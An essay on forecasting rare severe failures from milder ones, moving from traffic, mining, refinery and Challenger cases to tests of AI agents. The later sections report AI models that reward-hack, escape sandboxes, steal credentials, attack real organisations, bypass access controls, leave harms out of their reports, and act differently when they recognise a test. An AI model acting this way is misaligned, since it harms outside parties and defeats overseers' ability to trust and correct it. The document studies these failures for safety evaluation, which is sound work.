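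The later paper *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the same method to conflicts in simulated traffic. It cites comparisons in which extreme-value models predicted crash counts more accurately than regression models did. Those comparisons support using extreme-value models, but a model can be more accurate than regression and still be wrong by a large factor at a particular junction.

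Extending the curve to zero requires two assumptions. The first is that the process behaves smoothly enough for the pattern at observed margins to continue at unobserved ones (*Road safety of passing maneuvers*). The second is that collisions are the most extreme cases on the same spectrum as conflicts (*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, 2024). The 2024 paper ranks an encounter by how unusual it is for its setting, so an encounter closer than n others in the same situation has intensity n.

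The second assumption is plausible because two cars cannot collide without first being one second apart, then half a second, then a tenth. But the drivers who come within a second of each other may differ from the drivers who crash. For example, most short gaps at a junction might involve impatient drivers who are watching the other car, while most crashes involve drivers who never noticed the red light. The impatient drivers would brake or accelerate when the gap got too small, so their gaps would rarely get close to zero. The inattentive drivers would have too few encounters to affect the fitted curve, so the crash forecast would be too low.

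The margin must also reach zero exactly when the event the analyst wants to forecast occurs. For cars that drift off the road, researchers have used the time until a wheel crosses the road's edge as the margin. At zero the car has left the road, which has to happen before a roadside crash but does not always lead to one. Similarly, time to collision is zero both for a bump at 5 miles an hour and for a crash at 60, so an analyst forecasting deaths has to add speed to the model.

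### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that cutting the number of small accidents would cut serious injuries in proportion.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for Heinrich's original data and could not find them. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had not seen them either. In the first edition, Heinrich wrote that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". He changed this to "similar" in the second edition and added in the third that the accidents involved the same person, without explaining either change. In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, he mentioned for the first time that the study had covered more than 5,000 cases.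 If so, by his ratio, about 4,500 of them would have been accidents in which nobody was hurt, and Heinrich admitted that few records of such accidents existed.

Heinrich counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and noted that most of these were not fatalities, fractures or amputations, so his ratio did not compare deaths with lesser injuries. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with days off work in the same year had confirmed the ratio, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

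A single ratio also cannot fit different kinds of accidents. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. If the ratio applied, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Applying such a ratio to the coding agent could give a misleading forecast. If the agent made unrequested file changes in 2% of its 10 million monthly tasks, it would have 200,000 mild failures a month. At one severe failure for every 330 mild ones, the forecast would be about 600 deletions a month. If a formatting tool caused nine-tenths of the unrequested changes, fixing it would cut the forecast to about 60, even though deletions would be as common as before.

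Insurance claims provide some evidence on whether mild and severe injuries decline together. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance for 1999 to 2003. The frequency of claims under $2,000 fell the most. The frequency of claims between $10,000 and $50,000 fell about a third as much, and that of claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. Mild and severe injuries therefore did not decline equally, but the costly claims did become less frequent, so a weaker link is possible. Claim cost is only a rough measure of severity because it also depends on medical prices and wages.

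### Minor injuries and deaths in mines

A better test follows individual workplaces over time. Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. It used the number of incidents at each mine in one year to predict whether anyone would die there the next year. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

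Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of a death the following year rise with one more incident of that type. The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other three types of incident.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | no significant effect |
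| Injury needing medical treatment only | 1.19 | no significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

All four types of injury predicted deaths on their own, but much of that came from the size of the mine. A mine with more workers has more injuries of every kind and more deaths. After adjustment for mine size, the two most common types of injury no longer helped to predict deaths. The agent monitors that scored well by recognising hard tasks had the same flaw, with task difficulty in place of mine size.

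Events without injury remained significant, which makes sense because the ones mines have to report include roof falls, gas ignitions, floods, fires and hoist failures, all of which can kill people. Each event has a small effect, but 30 more in a year would raise the odds of a death by a factor of about 1.8. Manuele makes a similar exception to his argument, accepting that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity.

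Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total number of working days lost to injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines that lost none. After adjustment for hours worked, the ratio was 2.7, and mines that lost 16 days or fewer did not differ significantly from those that lost none. Over periods shorter than a year, none of the incident types predicted deaths, because almost all the counts were zero.

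These results show which mines are riskier than others, but not how many deaths to expect or whether preventing minor injuries would prevent deaths. A badly managed mine may have both more crushed fingers and more fatal roof falls, which would make crushed fingers a useful warning sign. But if the manager handed out better gloves, crushed fingers would stop being a useful sign, because their number would fall without the roof becoming any safer.

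### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that the site had reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries to a senior BP executive in July 2004. According to EHS Today, a trade magazine, contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the explosion happened.

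Meanwhile, leaks and spills from the refinery's equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's executives considered stepping in, but a vice-president told investigators that they decided against it because the personal injury rate had improved.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion, explained why the two trends could diverge. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents generally hurt one worker at a time. Fires and explosions result from causes such as corrosion, metal fatigue, excess pressure and faulty alarms. Requiring workers to wear harnesses prevents falls but doesn't stop pipes from corroding. BP also based bonuses partly on personal injury figures, which gave managers a reason to improve those figures and workers a reason not to report every injury.

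Milder versions of the accident had occurred in the same tower. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the final start-up as "more serious in degree but similar in kind". Operators had not reported the earlier cases, and managers had not looked for them in the computer records. Eight earlier incidents had involved the vent system, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

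Even a diligent analyst would have had trouble fitting a curve to those start-ups, because the gauge covered only the lowest part of the tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control screen showed a liquid level of 7.9 feet when the actual level was 158 feet. Nobody was measuring the relevant margin, which was the distance between the liquid and the top of the tower.

A single accident can show that a low injury rate does not rule out a disaster, but not how well leaks predict explosions, because investigators did not examine the refineries that had many leaks and never blew up. Texas City's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The warning was correct, but it took little foresight at a site where 23 workers had died since 1974, three of them in 2004.

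### O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the six field joints between segments. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast was 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

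Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of that discussion by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). The participants had a graph of the seven flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in these joints. The coldest of the seven had the most damage, but a flight at 75°F had more than the flights at moderate temperatures. The points formed a rough U shape, and the participants concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some still wanted to wait for warmer weather. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended launching on schedule.

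The graph left out the 16 flights without damage because the engineers thought they gave no information about the effect of temperature. All 16 had launched at 66°F or above. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

The same mistake is easy to make with test logs. If the company studies only the 200 runs in which its agent changed files without permission, it might find that half involved a particular programming language. That would be a warning sign if the language appeared in only a tenth of all runs, but not if it appeared in half of them.

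Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the 23 earlier flights with data to estimate the risk that statisticians could have reported to NASA before the Challenger launch. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* works through a similar calculation step by step. It first models the probability that hot gas erodes the main O-ring in one joint, at temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit and the leak-test pressure in use at the time:

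p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17t))

At 53°F the model gives 0.33, or two eroded joints out of six, which matches the coldest earlier flight. At 31°F it gives 0.95, or nearly all six. The 90% interval for the 31°F estimate is wide, from 0.5 to 1.0, because that temperature is 22 degrees below the coldest launch in the data.

An eroded O-ring is still a mild failure. The shuttle would be lost only if gas also got past the main O-ring and then past the backup. The National Academies estimated each of these steps separately:

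| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the main O-ring at 31°F | 0.95 | Regression on 23 flights |
| Gas then gets past it | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded O-rings |
| Gas then erodes the backup O-ring | 0.286 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The eroded backup fails | A (unknown) | No backup had ever failed |

Multiplying the steps gives 0.0792A for one joint, so the probability that at least one of the six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0792A)^6. If A, the backup's chance of failing, is 0.25, this is about 11%, close to the top of the 90% interval of 1.0% to 11.8%. If A is 0.5, it is 22%, and if the backup is certain to fail, it is 39%. In 1985 a Thiokol engineer had called the backup's chances a "jump ball", which suggests about 0.5. The flight data contained no evidence on this last step, so its probability had to come from engineering judgement.

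The regression on temperature covers only the first step. The National Academies found no significant effect of temperature on the later steps, but they had data on only 24 eroded O-rings, none from a launch colder than 53°F. Thiokol wrote to NASA that night that cold O-rings are harder and take longer to seal. The table therefore probably understates how likely the later steps were to go wrong at 31°F.

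The flight data support the idea that erosion was a step toward disaster. In the field joints, gas got past 29% of the O-rings that had eroded and only 1.5% of those that had not. The 29% comes from two cases out of seven, so the true rate is very uncertain, but the difference is large.

Challenger launched at 31°F, a field joint on the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. One launch cannot show whether the true risk was 13% or 39%. The statisticians also did their work after the accident, when everyone knew which part had failed, but participants in the teleconference before the launch had already identified both the part and the danger from cold. It would have been more useful for them to know that waiting for 60°F cut the estimated risk to roughly a sixth of its level at 31°F. They could not have learned this by counting losses, because 23 flights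 without a loss exclude only risks above about 12%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, and the count does not separate cold days from warm ones.

### When mild failures lead to severe ones

The probability of a severe failure S has two parts, depending on whether a mild failure M comes first:

P(S) = P(M) × P(S | M) + P(S without M)

Mild failures predict severe ones well if most severe failures begin as mild ones and if we can estimate P(S | M), the chance that a mild failure becomes severe. Heinrich's followers assumed that this chance was the same for all accidents. Traffic engineers estimate it from how quickly near misses become rarer as the safety margin approaches zero. For Challenger, the National Academies estimated it by breaking the path to a severe failure into shorter steps. At Texas City, almost all of the explosion risk came from events that didn't involve a worker's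 fall, while much more of it came through overfilled towers.

The company can test the coding agent's file changes the way the O-ring data were tested. Deletions are too rare to count, so the company picks an event closer to deletion, such as the agent writing a command that would erase a live database, whether or not the agent runs it. Suppose this happens in 6 of the 200 runs with unrequested file changes and in 10 of the other 9,800. The rates are 3% and 0.1%, so the file changes are a strong warning sign. If the rate were 0.1% in both groups, the file changes would not help forecast deletions.

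The company should compare runs of similar tasks, for the same reason that Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size. Long tasks give the agent more opportunities both to change files and to write dangerous commands. The company should also calculate the rate of dangerous commands separately for each cause of file changes.

In this example, 10 of the 16 dangerous commands came from runs without any unrequested file change, even though the two were strongly associated. A forecast based on file changes alone would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

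The number of files changed is a poor margin, since an agent can alter thousands of text files without getting any closer to deleting a database. A better margin would measure what still stood between the agent and a deletion: whether it had a working password, whether it had written the command, and whether only a confirmation prompt had stopped it. Many test logs record only the changes an agent completed, so a run stopped by the prompt looks the same as a run with no database in reach. The refinery's gauge had a similar flaw, giving a low reading for a tower that was nearly full.

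## Whether mild and severe failures of AI systems go together

AI developers can test whether minor misconduct makes serious failures more likely. They can train a model to misbehave in small ways, put it through many staged emergencies and count the serious failures. Mine inspectors could not run a similar experiment, because making a mine more careless could kill people. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a report that states the common assumption that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. If that is right, the company could learn something about deletions from minor misconduct that it can measure easily.

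### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward that depends on the result. Sometimes it gets the reward without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. It does little harm in a single training task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including through sabotage and deception. This spread from a narrow bad habit to broader misconduct is called emergent misalignment. Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders could not tell how much the result depended on them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking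 in Non-Production RL* repeated both versions of the experiment without those models or tasks and found some of the effect.

In a later, larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could game (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in their simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In a simplified simulation of one such attack, a model trained this way carried it out in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), while none of eight production models ever did. Anthropic kept the technical steps easy so that the simulation would measure willingness rather than skill.

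Qi and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier version, so differences between developers or model sizes cannot explain the result. Learning to cheat can evidently make severe failures more likely. But the size of the effect is unknown for models that cheat less during training, so a developer who finds cheating in 2% of training episodes cannot convert that figure into a probability of attack.

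The misconduct was also selective. Qi and colleagues found no self-preservation or sabotage of research, and the model behaved well wherever it had no obvious grader to satisfy. They write that the misalignment was very hard to detect with normal behavioural evaluations. A general alignment score would therefore have falsely reassured a developer, even though counting cheating on gameable tasks would have given a warning.

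Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat at chess, and some of their answers discussed subjugating humanity. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters became more active in one of them.

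### Rankings on ordinary chats and high-stakes scenarios

Researchers can also look for a link across models that nobody has deliberately made worse. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had 15 models from four companies write new replies, and a judge model flagged replies as misaligned. Most of the material was mundane. About two-thirds of the conversations in their larger WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

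They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to bring out high-stakes misconduct such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

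Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two rankings agree, and do not choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad safety trait that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common failures may account for much of Petri's overall score, in which case both rankings mostly measure the same faults. A model can lose marks in a Petri scenario by complying too readily, inventing facts or handling uncertainty badly, all of which also happen in ordinary chats.

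An overall failure rate can hide severe failures. Suppose model A has a mild failure in 20% of scenarios and a severe one in 0.1%, while model B has a mild failure in 10% and a severe one in 1%. If no scenario contains both, A fails in 20.1% of scenarios and B in 11%, so B ranks as safer even though it has ten times as many severe failures. Anyone with Petri's scenario-level results could check for this by ranking the models again on the most severe failures alone.

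Release date may also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve as models get newer will rank the models in much the same order. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since using an older OpenAI model as the judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models. Even a perfect ranking would not give the company a deletion rate. Forecasts from chat data were also much less accurate for failures in agent-like tasks than for failures in conversation.

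### A general factor and its exception

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, avoided part of this problem by scoring individual behaviours separately. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to long-term sabotage. Many scenarios gave the model conflicting instructions or increased the pressure over several turns. A judge model scored each response from 1 (the exact failure under test) to 5 (exemplary behaviour). On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings.

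Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 60.2% of the variation, compared with 7.8% for the next. Strategic deception, one of the most serious behaviours on the list, had the highest correlation with this factor, at 0.963. On this evidence, a model's behaviour in milder scenarios is quite informative about how it will behave when a scenario tempts it to deceive.

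Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but a correlation of that size explains only about 1% of the variation. With 24 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so it is safer to call the two unrelated than opposed. The direction is also unclear. If 5 is the best score, a negative correlation means that generally better-behaved models did slightly worse on self-preservation, but Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way when they discuss the factor. If the correlation is near zero, a model's general score would be almost no help in forecasting this behaviour.

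Sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, had the weakest positive correlation, at 0.232. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it, which left little variation for any other score to predict. Every rare failure presents the same problem. If none of 24 agents deletes a database during testing, the correlation between deletions and any milder fault cannot be calculated.

Petrova and Burden caution that scores could rise together without a shared trait causing it, because developers train their models against many kinds of misconduct at once. A failure that no developer had thought to train against might then be as common in a model with a high score as in one with a low score.

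### Harmful workarounds after ordinary errors

A model's behaviour may change when something goes wrong in its surroundings. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a website, and simulated seven everyday problems, including a missing file, a permission error and a web page that no longer existed. Nobody attacked or misled the agents. The researchers looked for 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including bypassing access controls, exposing private data and contacting strangers. A language model graded each instance as low, medium or high severity, and its grades matched human experts' grades 89% of the time.

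Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one harmful behaviour of medium or high severity. Such behaviour occurred with every combination of model and agent software tested. In one run, an agent without permission to read a file searched the computer's logs and found that it had administrator rights. It used them to print the system's stored settings, which exposed the protected information and an unrelated secret key. Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user.

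As a check, Jha and colleagues applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without errors. They found two low-severity behaviours, one of medium severity and none of high severity. A tester who saw only these runs would have concluded that the agents hardly ever misbehave, even mildly. The company's sandbox may be just as misleading if every password works and every file is where it should be. Suppose its agent misbehaves in 0.25% of runs without an error and 65% of runs with one. If 1 real task in 20 meets an error, the overall rate is about 3.5%, or 14 times the rate in error-free runs.

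The results also conflict with the idea that models can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the older GPT-4o in Petrova and Burden's scenarios (4.53 against 3.69). But Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 harmful behaviours became more common at each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These five behaviours take skill and persistence, and include scanning for resources outside the task and getting around access restrictions. A newer model can therefore be more honest and harder to manipulate, but still do more damage when it meets an obstacle.

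### When agents under test reached real systems

Cybersecurity tests at Anthropic led to severe failures outside the laboratory. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and the fourth in September.

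In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user account.

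Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults that it had already seen in milder forms. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The other is recklessness, as when Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. These milder cases showed the kind of failure to come, but Anthropic says its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both a real and a simulated environment.

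Without the configuration error, the models' commands would have reached only dummy systems or failed, and a reviewer might have recorded them as a minor breach of the rules. The error also gave the models evidence that their targets were real, which Mythos 5 mostly explained away. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

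The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar but harmless case. All five leading models it tested on hacking tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). They tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). When a configuration error made one test impossible to complete, a model wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute.

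Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity, so the seven runs amount to about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The failure's elicitation probability was therefore high in those circumstances, and it was rare because the circumstances were rare.

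The newer Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic also measured mild biased reasoning during training, such as when a model broke a rule because "the tests won't check this". The table compares the rate of such reasoning late in training with the results of two simulations. One recreated the hacking exercise, and the other gave models tasks they could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox.

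| Model | Mild biased reasoning in training | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% | 0% |

Of the four models, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild failures and by far the highest rate of severe harm. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and their training tasks differed, which makes the mild rates hard to compare. Anthropic calls the relation between mild and severe failures unclear. A narrower warning sign tracked severe harm only slightly better. In certain computer-use tasks, models excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was simulated. Late in training, this happened in 0.14% of Mythos 5's episodes and 0.022% of Mythos 5.1's, but also in 0.21% of Opus 5's.

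The two severe measures did not correlate with each other either. Their Spearman correlation was exactly zero across the eight models on which Anthropic ran both simulations. With so few models, a moderate correlation could still exist, but a company that wants to predict severe failures from mild ones should first decide which kind of severe failure it wants to predict.

### Holding capability fixed

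The company can test whether mild and severe failures are linked in its own agent. It probably has earlier versions of the agent and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one, it measures the rate of a mild failure, such as unrequested file changes, and the rate of a severe one, such as deleting a live database. If there are no actual deletions to count, it counts commands that would erase the database. It also needs a general capability score for each one, such as the share of hard tasks completed.

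Capability has to be in the comparison because it can affect both rates. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general alignment factor and a standard index of capability. If r_ms is the correlation between the mild and severe rates, and r_mc and r_sc are their correlations with capability, the correlation that remains with capability held fixed is

(r_ms − r_mc × r_sc) / √[(1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_sc²)]

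Suppose the mild and severe failure rates have a correlation of 0.54, the average between pairs of behaviours in Petrova and Burden's data, and each has a correlation of −0.72 with capability. After controlling for capability, the correlation between the two rates is only 0.04, so the mild rate adds almost nothing to a prediction of the severe rate based on capability. If each rate had a correlation of −0.4 with capability instead, the correlation after controlling for capability would be 0.45.

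Differences in capability can also hide a link between mild and severe failures. Suppose more capable agents make fewer careless file changes but are better at getting around obstacles, as in Jha and colleagues' results. Capability might then have a correlation of −0.5 with the mild failure rate and 0.5 with the severe failure rate. If the two failure rates had zero correlation overall, their correlation after controlling for capability would be 0.33.

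A convincing result needs a fair number of models. The remaining correlation must exceed about 0.41 to be statistically distinguishable from zero with 24 models, and about 0.75 with eight. Checkpoints from one training run provide more data points and keep the developer and basic design the same. But neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so 50 of them provide much less information than 50 separate models.

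Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 allow a rough version of the checkpoint test. The model showed mild biased reasoning in 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.7% of episodes early, midway and late in training. Over the same period, its average score for biased reasoning in deliberately stressful scenarios improved from about 4.4 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. Someone tracking only the mild rate would have missed this improvement and might also miss a deterioration.

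If the mild measure includes the severe failure, the two will be correlated by construction. The security company Gray Swan publishes rates of reward hacking that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Rates that differ this much between models are useful for testing whether mild and severe failures go together. But in one example of reward hacking from Gray Swan's tests, an agent clearing space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team still needed. To forecast deletions, the company would have to count that case as severe and remove it from the mild rate.

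An agent may also have a low rate of mild failures because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Comparing the two models on tasks that they recognise as tests would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

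Instructions can lower the rate of mild failures without removing the risk of severe ones. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. A company should therefore give every version of its agent the same instructions when it measures the rate of mild failures.

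Finally, the company can use data from older versions to predict the newest version's rate of deletions, first from capability alone and then from capability and the rate of file changes. If including file changes does not improve the prediction over several releases, the company should leave them out of its forecast.

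## Importance sampling of likely failures

The company can use its failure predictor to choose which tasks to test. If the agent deletes production data in 1 task in 100,000, a random test of 20,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no deletions. Importance sampling tests more of the tasks most likely to fail, then corrects the result for that choice.

### How weighting corrects a biased test

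Let p(x) be the share of real tasks that are of kind x (earlier, this symbol stood for an elicitation probability). Let q(x) be the share of test tasks of that kind, and f(x) the probability that the agent deletes data on such a task. The base rate is the average of f over real tasks. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

base rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The second sum is an average over tasks drawn from q, the proposal distribution, so the company can estimate it by testing. The company draws n tasks from q, scores each run that ends in a deletion as p(x)/q(x) and every other run as zero, and averages the n scores. If a kind of task is 50 times as common in the test as in real use, each deletion on it scores 1/50.

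If q(x) is above zero for every task on which the agent can fail, this estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true base rate. The company must also know how much more often it tested each kind of task than users would request it, so the method does not apply directly to a red-team set whose cases testers picked by hand.

Suppose the predictor rates 1% of tasks in real use as risky, and the company runs 10,000 tests on these and 10,000 on the other 99%. Risky tasks are then half of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated base rate is the total weight of the tests that end in a deletion, divided by 20,000. Each deletion on a risky task therefore adds 1 in a million to the estimate, and each deletion on another task adds 99 in a million.

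The true rate is 1 in 100,000, or 100 deletions a month. The table compares a good predictor with a poor one. The tasks rated risky account for 90% of these deletions with the good predictor and 10% with the poor one.

| | Good predictor (90%) | Poor predictor (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deletions in 10,000 risky tests | 9 | 1 |
| Expected deletions in 10,000 other tests | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the other tests show none | 99% | 91% |
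| Typical estimate | 0.9 in 100,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of an estimate within a factor of 3 of the truth | 97% | 2% |
| Average estimate over many repetitions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

With the good predictor, the test finds about nine deletions and the forecast is 90 a month. A random test would need 900,000 tasks to find as many. With the poor predictor, the test finds about one deletion among the risky tasks and usually none among the rest, so the typical estimate is ten times too low. The estimate is still right on average, because about 9% of tests include a deletion on an ordinary task, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. A company that runs the test once will most likely get the low figure. Random testing would have been better in this case, with a little over half the variance, because most deletions occur on ordinary tasks and only half of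 the tasks tested were ordinary.

The company cannot tell from this result which predictor it has, because a good predictor would also produce one deletion among the risky tasks and none elsewhere if the true rate were 1 in a million. It should therefore report the two groups separately. With no deletions in 10,000 ordinary tasks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 deletions a month from that group. Testing more risky tasks cannot lower this limit. Any smaller figure depends on separate evidence that the predictor identifies dangerous tasks, such as the test with withheld failure modes.

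Weighting also magnifies some grading errors. If the grader wrongly reports a deletion in 1 harmless run in 10,000, the tests on ordinary tasks will contain about one false report. That report adds 99 in a million to the estimate, ten times the true rate. A false report on a risky task adds a hundredth as much. Reviewers should therefore check every deletion reported on an ordinary task, and there will be few to check.

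### The best proposal and the number of tests it needs

If the agent either always or never deletes data on a given task, the best proposal draws only failing tasks, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single test gives that rate exactly. Building this proposal would require knowing the failures and their rate in advance, so evaluators can only try to approximate it.

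An agent's outcomes are partly random, which changes the target. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that the variance is then lowest when

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

A task with 100 times the risk should be over-represented by a factor of ten. With the good predictor, risky tasks are about 900 times as dangerous as the others, so they should be over-represented by a factor of about 30, which gives them 23% of the tests. With the poor predictor, they are only 11 times as dangerous and should get 3%. The company's even split gave risky tasks too many tests with the good predictor and far too many with the poor one.

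*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to settle on the true rate. A failure drawn at random from those that would occur in real use must almost always add only a small fraction of the true rate to the estimate if the test includes it. With the good predictor, nine in ten of these failures would each add a tenth of the true rate. With the poor one, nine in ten would each add about ten times the true rate, so the estimate cannot settle until the test is much larger.

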